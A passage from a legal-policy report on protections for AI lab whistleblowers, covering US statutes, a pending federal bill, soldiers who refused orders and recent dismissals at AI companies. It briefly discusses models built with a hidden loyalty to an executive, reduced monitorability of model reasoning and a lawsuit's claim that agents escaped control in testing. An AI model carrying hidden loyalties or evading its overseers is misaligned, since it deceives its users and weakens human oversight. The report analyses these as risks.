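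The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so an engineer who objects to a purely military model may have no breach to report. The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of the largest models, has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can send it one, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so if her employer finds out and fires her, she will probably have to rely on American law.

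## What does federal law protect now, and what would the proposed bills add?

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that most federal protection for them depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and that warnings about AI usually fit none of the categories. Some lab staff could still be helped by laws that protect people who report fraud, mainly on investors, or by laws that protect employees of government contractors. A bill written for AI staff has been before Congress since May 2025.

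### Reports of fraud

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It protects an employee of a publicly traded company who reports what she reasonably believes is securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or mail, wire or bank fraud. She may report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and she can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

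The act covers AI staff at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. It usually doesn't cover staff at labs that aren't publicly traded. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of private firms that work for public companies. But that case concerned advisers to mutual funds, and lower courts have been reluctant to apply it to every supplier.

Wire fraud covers most schemes to get money by deceiving people electronically. The Labor Department's review board has held that the victims need not be shareholders. Federal law could therefore protect an engineer at a public company who reports a plan to defraud customers by selling them a model with a hidden loyalty.

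The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private companies, and an employee who wins under it receives double back pay. But it protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court settled this in 2018 in a case brought by Paul Somers, who had complained to senior management at a property company and lost his job before he contacted the SEC. An engineer at a private lab who tells her manager that the lab misled investors, and loses her job the next day, would probably have no claim under either act unless she had already reported to the SEC.

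### Must she prove that the lab wanted to punish her?

Trevor Murray researched mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views, and he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him in February 2012, soon after giving him a very good performance review. A jury awarded him about $900,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

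In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not have to prove retaliatory intent. Under Sarbanes-Oxley's contributing-factor test, an employer can be liable even if it bore the employee no ill will. In 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again because of a different error in the jury instructions and ordered a new trial, which left Murray without a final judgment 13 years after he lost his job.

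The ruling matters for AI staff because few managers write down that they are punishing someone. Managers at a lab might sincerely believe that they dismissed a safety researcher because her team no longer trusted her. If the team stopped trusting her because of her report, she could win without showing that anyone meant to harm her.

### Labs with government contracts

Two similar statutes protect employees of government contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. One (10 U.S.C. 4701) covers companies that work for the Defense Department or NASA, and the other (41 U.S.C. 4712) covers those that work for most other agencies. An employee may report gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a violation of law, as long as it relates to a federal contract or grant.

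Both statutes also protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and neither requires that danger to relate to a contract. An engineer who works only on a consumer chatbot may have protection if her employer also sells models to the Army, even if what she reports is legal. A judge might still require some connection to the government's business, since Congress wrote these statutes to protect public money and programmes. The statutes protect reports to Congress, an inspector general, an official who oversees the contract, the Justice Department or somebody at the company whose job includes investigating misconduct, but not reports to journalists.

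It can be hard to tell whether a lab is a contractor. In 2025 the Pentagon gave an award worth up to $200 million to OpenAI Public Sector, a separate company in the OpenAI group. The award was an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most procurement rules. If OpenAI dismissed an engineer who worked for a different part of the group, it could argue that her employer held no contract, or that the agreement was not a contract in the statute's sense. The statutes also exclude many disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies, which have their own rules.

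An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the agency's inspector general. She can sue if the agency rejects her complaint or has not ordered a remedy within 210 days. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the civilian statute does not override an agreement to arbitrate, so a lab may be able to keep the dispute out of court.

The exception for official orders is more worrying in a power grab. A contractor may not punish a whistleblower because an official asked it to, but it may if the official had authority to give the order and left the company no discretion. Suppose a lab engineer discovers that a model bound for the Pentagon secretly serves the President's faction, and she tells an inspector general. A defence official might then order the lab to remove her from the project. In May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, a bill that would protect contractors' staff from reprisals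 ordered by federal employees (Congressional Record, 2026).

### What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act cover?

The main proposal for AI staff is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version, H.R. 3460.

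The text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI violation", which can be either of two things:

- a violation of federal law that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that somebody commits in the course of it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

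The other subject is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that a contractor's laptop gives access to the weights of the lab's best model could report this, even if nobody has stolen the weights and no law requires better security.

The bill is much broader than California's SB 53. It sets no minimum number of deaths and no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it also protects staff who do not work on safety. An employee needs only a reasonable belief to be protected. The bill also covers the case of the chief executive's hidden loyalty better than the state laws do, because a plan to corrupt government software could endanger national security without killing anyone.

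Under the bill's wording, the violation is the failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. This is narrower than the description by Sayidali and colleagues, who say the bill protects people who disclose such a danger. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and writes to a senator the same afternoon. Her managers have not had a chance to respond, so the lab could argue that she had no violation to report. She would be much safer if she told her manager first and the manager kept to the planned release date. A court might read the bill more generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

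The AI bill would let an employee report to the U.S. Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague whom she reasonably believes can investigate or act. Sarbanes-Oxley specifies a federal agency, but the AI bill leaves out the word "federal", so it might also protect a report to California's Attorney General. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups.

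The bill also covers former staff and independent contractors. The text Grassley introduced already includes contractors in its definition of a "covered individual", although Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version, proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill, strengthens his proposal by adding them. The bill would protect a freelancer whom a lab pays to attack its models. Its protection is less clear for a tester employed by an outside evaluation firm, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. The firm could not punish her, but she might struggle to sue the lab for pressing the firm to take her off the project.

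### How would she enforce it?

A whistleblower would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the burdens of proof from an aviation safety law (49 U.S.C. 42121), as Sarbanes-Oxley does, so the ruling in Murray's case would probably apply.

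The bill would let an employee sue up to six years after the retaliation, or up to three years after she learned the important facts. But she must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, and the aviation law allows only 90 days. An engineer who spent four months looking for another job before seeing a lawyer might therefore have lost her claim.

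Under the bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $800,000 in back pay, plus interest. That could be less than the equity she lost, and the bill does not say whether lost equity counts as back pay.

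Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive an employee's rights against retaliation, and a lab could not force her into arbitration or mediation before she sought relief. This would close a gap in the protection for contractors' staff, but it would apply only to those rights. The bill would not make it an offence to write a misleading confidentiality agreement, nor would it give any agency the power to fine a lab for one, as the SEC can when an agreement discourages reports to SEC staff.

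### "Any lawful act"

The bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting or assisting an investigation, but it has no clause about refusing to work. If an engineer refused to help release a dangerous model and also told her manager that the lab was ignoring the danger, the lab could not punish her for what she said, but it could argue that it fired her for not doing her job.

Congress has protected refusals in other dangerous industries. Since 1992, federal law has protected nuclear workers who refuse to take part in a practice that breaks nuclear safety law, if they have told their employer what is illegal about it. The AI bill could copy that clause, but the clause would protect only refusals of illegal instructions. To cover work that is lawful but dangerous, Congress would also have to protect refusals based on a "substantial and specific danger", the standard the bill uses for reports.

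The word "lawful" causes a separate problem because the bill does not address reports that contain trade secrets. The 1833(b) immunity from trade-secret claims does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The lab could sue an employee for disclosing its test results in such a report, and could then defeat her retaliation claim by arguing that the report was not a "lawful act".

The bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" but does not forbid it, so any argument that she was reporting a violation of law would be weak. She could better argue that Congress could not have meant to protect such reports and still let labs sue over them. Most useful warnings about a model contain something confidential, so the protection would be worth little if the lab's reading were correct.

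Courts have faced a similar question under Sarbanes-Oxley, which also protects a "lawful act". In 2007 a federal judge in Virginia held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not entitle a former JDS Uniphase employee to keep company documents that her confidentiality agreement required her to return. Other courts have ruled more favorably for employees who took only what they needed for a report. One sentence extending the 1833(b) immunity to every report that the AI bill protects would settle most of this uncertainty. Without it, a careful employee would describe the danger to an official in general terms and let the official demand the test results.

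The table compares existing law with the bill for a confidential report to a suitable federal official, leaving aside any trade-secret claim.

| What the employee reports | Securities laws | Contractor statutes, if the lab is a contractor | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab told investors that a model had passed a test it failed | Protected | Only if the lie relates to a federal contract | Protected |
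| Managers ignored evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but broke no law | Not protected | Probably protected | Protected |
| Poor security could let a foreign government steal model weights | Only if the lab also misled investors | Protected if it breaches the contract's security rules or endangers the public | Protected |
| The lab is selling the Army a model with a hidden loyalty | Probably protected at a public company | Protected | Protected |

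### Arguments for and against the bill

Grassley says that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong. Twenty-two groups supported the bill in a 2025 letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible for it. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes their argument that industry insiders, not regulators, have usually been the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

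Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. They argue that if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Under the bill, she would have had a good case once managers had heard her warning and carried on.

A lab could object that the bill is vague. Researchers disagree about which models are dangerous, and the phrase "appropriately respond" could lead a jury to second-guess a technical decision. Business groups raised a similar objection to California's law, which at least has a casualty threshold. The federal bill would also cover almost any employer whose staff use AI, so both a researcher at OpenAI and a warehouse worker who thought a scheduling program was causing accidents could rely on it.

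Federal employees have relied on the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so the wording is more familiar than this objection implies. In 2004 the government fired Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, after she told the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. The appeals court in her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 it held that her warning about a busy parkway was protected, though nobody had predicted a catastrophe.

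The same approach would filter out some weak claims under the AI bill. A test result showing that a model gives real help with a virus would probably qualify. A researcher who believes a future system will escape human control would have more trouble establishing likelihood and timing, as she would in New York. The bill's breadth is easier to defend than its vagueness, because the bill only stops employers from punishing people. It does not require a lab to delay a release or an official to act on a report.

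### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause overriding state law. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously let Vera English, a laboratory technician who had reported radioactive contamination, sue General Electric under state law even though she had a federal remedy as a nuclear whistleblower. If the bill passes, an AI lab employee in California or New York could probably use its protection alongside her state's.

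In June 2026 Obernolte published a discussion draft of a larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which would regulate AI development nationally and contains its own whistleblower protections. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would require labs to report incidents to federal regulators, and each violation could cost a lab up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection would stay in force.

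Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's apply to every industry, so they should survive federal preemption. SB 53's whistleblower sections apply only to frontier developers and are much more likely to be preempted. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of law, and a lab that breaks its own safety framework violates the law only because of SB 53. If the federal act removed the duty to follow the framework and put nothing similar in its place, section 1102.5 would no longer protect a California employee who reported such a breach. An employee in New York would lose less, since section 740 protects reports of dangerous activities whether or not they are legal.

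Sayidali and colleagues say that Grassley's bill, the defence-bill amendment and, "to an extent", the Great American AI Act meet the usual standards for whistleblower law, such as protecting reports made on a reasonable belief, whether inside or outside the company, and barring forced arbitration. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest. It would be a bad deal for AI staff if Congress overrode the state laws and gave them weaker protection than Grassley has proposed. Obernolte sponsors both H.R. 3460 and the Great American AI Act, so he could avoid this by adding the text of H.R. 3460 to the larger act.

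### Where do the bills stand?

Neither version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had moved beyond introduction by mid-June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Senate had referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025.

On 24 June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, then submitted amendment SA 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792 and thought in August that it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that it was one of more than 200 amendments senators submitted that day, and that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later but had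 neither approved nor rejected it.

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The two chambers must agree on a single text, and their negotiators can add or drop a provision such as SA 6115 without a separate vote on it. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists documents from the House's work on the bill but no agreed text.

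This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. That includes S. 1792, H.R. 3460, the Senate's bill for contractors' staff, and the defence bill with any amendments to it. The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August. Grassley and Obernolte could reintroduce the same whistleblower text on the first day of the new Congress, but it would need new committee referrals and votes in both chambers.

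## What has happened to soldiers and lab employees who refused or reported?

### What soldiers say they would do

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso reported in The Conversation that about four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey such orders. Only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", another 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent declined to comment.

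When the troops described unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter wrote of orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, which is close to the legal test of manifest illegality. The most common specific example was harming civilians, which 26 per cent mentioned. Fewer troops said they would disobey a particular order, such as one to torture someone, than said they would disobey unlawful orders in general. Reminding them that shooting civilians breaks international law raised the share willing to disobey by eight percentage points.

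The survey cannot show how many of these people would refuse in practice. Respondents risk nothing by answering, and when a question calls an order "unlawful", they don't have to judge whether it is lawful, which is the hardest part. A real order is presumed lawful, and a lawyer has often approved it. Later that year, American forces still carried out the legally doubtful strikes on suspected drug boats. The survey answers may still have been sincere, since many of the people involved probably believed the government's account of the law.

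Some troops sought independent advice through the National Institute of Military Justice's Orders Project, which puts service members in touch with outside lawyers. The institute's president, Frank Rosenblatt, told reporters in late 2025 that calls had increased since the boat strikes began, and that some callers were staff officers involved in planning the strikes. Asking a lawyer is sensible for a soldier in doubt, but it is not a refusal, and the strikes continued. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded American forces in the region, announced in October 2025 that he would retire long before such a posting usually ends. Press reports said he had questioned the strikes, but he gave no public reason for retiring.

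### What happened to soldiers who refused

Yolanda Huet-Vaughn was a family doctor in Kansas and a captain in the Army Reserve. When the Army called her up for the Gulf War, she left her unit and announced that she would not take part in a war she considered immoral and illegal. In 1991 a court-martial convicted her of desertion and sentenced her to 30 months' confinement and dismissal from the service. She spent about eight months in prison.

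In 1995 the highest military appeals court upheld Huet-Vaughn's conviction. She had wanted to present evidence about her motives and the Nuremberg principles, but the judges held that it was irrelevant because nobody had ordered her to commit a particular war crime. In their view, the Nuremberg principles concerned individual acts in wartime, not a government's decision to go to war.

Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq with his unit in June 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. He offered to serve in Afghanistan instead, but the Army charged him with missing his unit's departure, and with conduct unbecoming an officer for publicly criticizing the war. As in Michael New's case, the military judge would not let him argue that the deployment was unlawful.

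Watada escaped prison because of a procedural mistake. Before his trial in February 2007, he signed a statement admitting that he did not board the plane. The judge thought this was a confession, Watada disagreed, and the judge declared a mistrial. A federal court then blocked a second trial on the main charges because the Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. The government dropped its appeal in 2009, and the Army discharged Watada under other than honourable conditions, without any court having ruled on whether he was right about the war.

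Soldiers who refused to kill civilians in front of them have fared better. At Calley's trial, James Dursi and Robert Maples testified that they had refused his orders to shoot villagers at My Lai. The Army prosecuted neither man. Prosecuting them would have been hard without proving in open court what the order was. But their refusals did not save the villagers, because other soldiers did the shooting.

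Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, achieved more by intervening and reporting. He landed between American troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. He then reported the killing to his superiors, which helped bring about an order to stop it. Some Americans treated him as a traitor for years, and the Army did not award him the Soldier's Medal until 1998.

These few cases closely match the legal rules. Huet-Vaughn and Watada objected to a whole war, and the courts would not consider their reasons. Dursi and Maples refused an order that anyone could see was criminal. An engineer who objects to the race to build advanced AI is more like Watada than Dursi, even if her fears turn out to be justified.

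### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack that July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

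OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI later said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

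Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a new OpenAI model whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their work, which included trying to get several companies to agree on limits for such models.

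Each of them describes different conduct:

- Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while it was going on.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
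- Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

These accounts are detailed, but OpenAI has not published the evidence that would confirm or contradict them. A company may have good reasons for keeping personnel files private, but unless OpenAI at least describes the rule each person broke, their former colleagues cannot tell what they are allowed to do. The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

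The dismissals were more controversial because on 12 September Sam Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers argue in their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because OpenAI has not identified the information or the recipient. A company can also give auditors access and still forbid its staff to send them other material.

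In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He had previously angered managers by giving board members a memo that criticised the company's security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

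### Does any statute protect the three?

Whether the law protects the three people widely called whistleblowers depends mostly on whom they told. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who wrote that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one.

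Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports to a manager or to another employee with authority to investigate. METR had been asked to investigate, but its staff are not OpenAI employees. All three could probably show that they were covered employees under SB 53, given their work on monitoring and safety cases, but that law also protects only reports to the recipients it lists. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would not help either, since METR is neither a government agency nor a law firm.

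The researchers' own accounts therefore weaken their legal position. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, or Balesni for talking too much to outsiders, it probably broke no whistleblower law. If they proved that they had followed company policy, they would defeat a claim against them for breach of confidence, but an employer can dismiss an at-will employee who has followed every rule.

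A better claim would rest on what they said inside the company. Balesni discussed the loss of monitorability, the ability to follow a model's reasoning, with people who had authority over him. Those conversations could be protected disclosures if he had reasonable cause to believe that this loss created a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, or that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. He would have to show that the disclosures contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information.

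Wang's case would depend heavily on how OpenAI treated other staff who opened the wrong email and reported it. If they kept their jobs, a court could doubt the company's explanation for dismissing her. She would still need to identify a protected report that OpenAI was punishing her for, because an unfair dismissal is not automatically retaliation.

Bullock's reluctance to protect disclosures to any outside group is reasonable, since an employee could choose one with weak security or close ties to a competitor. That reason is less persuasive when the outsider is an investigator the lab itself appointed. A law could protect honest answers to that investigator's questions without letting employees send secrets to anyone they like.

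### Official inquiries

The letter is a request for changes at OpenAI and contains no threat of a lawsuit. Politicians responded quickly. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until there was independent oversight. The company is not obliged to comply with their request.

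California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers. He sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena at about the time of the dismissals, as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents, and sued the company on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The suit concerns the hacks, not the treatment of the three researchers. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored its internal policies. He also says the company admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

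According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An employee who had those details could give them to him in confidence. She would be reporting suspected lawbreaking to a public official, so section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity should both protect her. Neither would protect her if she gave METR the same details without permission.

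### An engineer at xAI and an executive at OpenAI

In June 2026 Devin Kim sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He had joined xAI in 2024 and soon risen to a leadership position. According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Kim alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected safety measures for the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment.

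Kim complained to people inside the company, who probably count as recipients under section 1102.5. The section also forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes he may disclose a violation, which could help Kim if Ba wanted to stop the presentation. It is harder to show that Kim's complaints disclosed a violation. Kim alleges in his lawsuit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI could reply that predicting future lawbreaking does not disclose a violation. SB 53 would have let him avoid this problem for complaints about the most serious dangers, but it took effect about three months after his dismissal.

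OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to determine an employer's motive. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and had told colleagues that the company's measures against child-exploitation material were not effective enough. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

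California law gives little protection to employees who object to a lawful product. A warning about child-exploitation material could be protected if Beiermeister gave it to someone with authority and had reasonable cause to think the company was breaking the law. SB 53 would not apply, because these harms fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. She would need evidence that the warning contributed to her dismissal, such as messages between the executives who made the decision. If the discrimination complaint was genuine and OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar complaints, the company would have a strong defence.

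### Testimony from a former Anthropic researcher

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council that he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction (Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026)).

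News reports called Coxon a whistleblower, but he has no obvious retaliation claim because Anthropic did not dismiss him. The law would matter more to a current employee who gave the same testimony. In New York, section 740 treats an elected local body as a public body, so disclosures to the council can be protected. In California, section 1102.5 covers testimony to a public body holding a hearing, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of law. A general warning about extinction does not disclose a violation, and a New York judge might find it too speculative.

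Revealing trade secrets at a public hearing is also risky, because the federal immunity requires disclosure in confidence. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, partly addressed this by inviting current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). A confidential report of suspected lawbreaking to a council official could qualify for the immunity.

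### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular, but Korbak and colleagues do not claim that this had anything to do with her dismissal.

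The signatories took much less legal risk than someone who hands over test results, because they asked for a policy and did not need to disclose company secrets. California also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or threaten to fire them over politics (Labor Code sections 1101 and 1102). The state's highest court held in 1979 that this protection covers support for a cause as well as a candidate. A petition to the government would probably qualify, but the federal labour law on group protests might not cover the letter because it was mainly about public safety.

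Their numbers also protected them in practice. OpenAI could replace three researchers, but dismissing 394 would have disrupted its work and damaged its reputation. Six of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names. But a joint letter works for opinions that many people already share. It could not have exposed a hidden loyalty that only two engineers knew about, unless one of them was willing to disclose it.

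### Do whistleblower laws work?

Few people win retaliation cases. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided, and 6.5 per cent of those that reached an administrative judge. The act already had the contributing-factor test, but Moberly found that many employees lost before an investigator or judge applied it, because they had missed a deadline, or because the act did not cover their company or what they had reported. He also thought that officials had read the law too narrowly.

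These percentages probably make the law look weaker than it is, because employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims and the figures leave out managers who decided not to punish somebody for fear of a lawsuit. The figures are also almost 20 years old, and Congress has since doubled the time allowed for filing a complaint. But the reason claims failed early should worry AI staff, because a complaint based on Korbak's conversations with METR would fail at the same preliminary stage, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

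Employees brought to light 17 per cent of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, according to *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. Auditors exposed 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The study could include only frauds that somebody discovered, so it does not show what share of all fraud employees expose.

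Of the employees the study could identify, 82 per cent said that they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result of speaking up. Employees often perceive retaliation in less dramatic cases too. In a 2020 survey of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit research group, 79 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. That figure includes treatment much milder than dismissal, and some respondents may have blamed their reports for problems that had other causes.

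Dyck and his co-authors found stronger evidence for the effect of money. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. This happens most often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds in the study, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health-care fraud might be easier for staff to notice, but the gap is large, and a reward can make up for a lost career, which back pay seldom does.

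The New York City Council is considering a similar reward, which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. If those fines matched the maximum under SB 53, even a share as large as the SEC's highest reward would come to $300,000 per violation, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

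## Should AI lab employees have a legal duty to refuse?

Suppose the chief executive of a large AI lab in California tells an engineer to use a model to break into election officials' accounts, to build a hidden loyalty to him into a model the lab sells to the armed forces, and to withhold a worrying test result that no rule requires the lab to publish. The table shows her current legal position on each instruction, and that of a soldier given a comparable order.

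| | Break into the accounts | Build in the loyalty | Withhold the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obeying a crime? | Yes | Probably, as fraud on the government | No, unless the lab lies about the result |
| May she refuse safely? | Yes, though she may have to sue | Yes, if a judge agrees that the work would break a specific law | No |
| Whom may she tell? | Police, prosecutors, the election officials, a lawyer, a manager who can act | The same kinds of people, the Pentagon's inspector general and members of Congress | Managers and, in some cases, certain officials |
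| What could she lose? | Her job for refusing; her liberty for obeying | The same, and her security clearance if she mishandles classified material | Her job for refusing; her job and damages for telling the press |
| A soldier's position | Guilty if he obeys | Free to refuse, and may have to report the plot | Guilty if he refuses |

### The three instructions under present law

Federal and Californian computer-crime laws forbid the break-in, and the chief executive's instruction is no defence. The engineer could even warn the election officials. They work for a local government agency, so section 1102.5 of the Labor Code and the federal trade-secret immunity should cover a confidential report to them. But the lab could still dismiss her the same day, and she might spend years suing it. The timing could matter a great deal if she has unvested equity. Antonin (2026) notes in *Good people refuse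 to do bad things*, an essay on engineers' responsibilities, that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested.

A sergeant in a military cyber unit would have equally good reason to refuse. Under a federal statute, members of the armed forces who interfere with an election officer's duties face up to five years in prison. An ordinary person would recognise the order as illegal, so the sergeant could not rely on superior orders as a defence.

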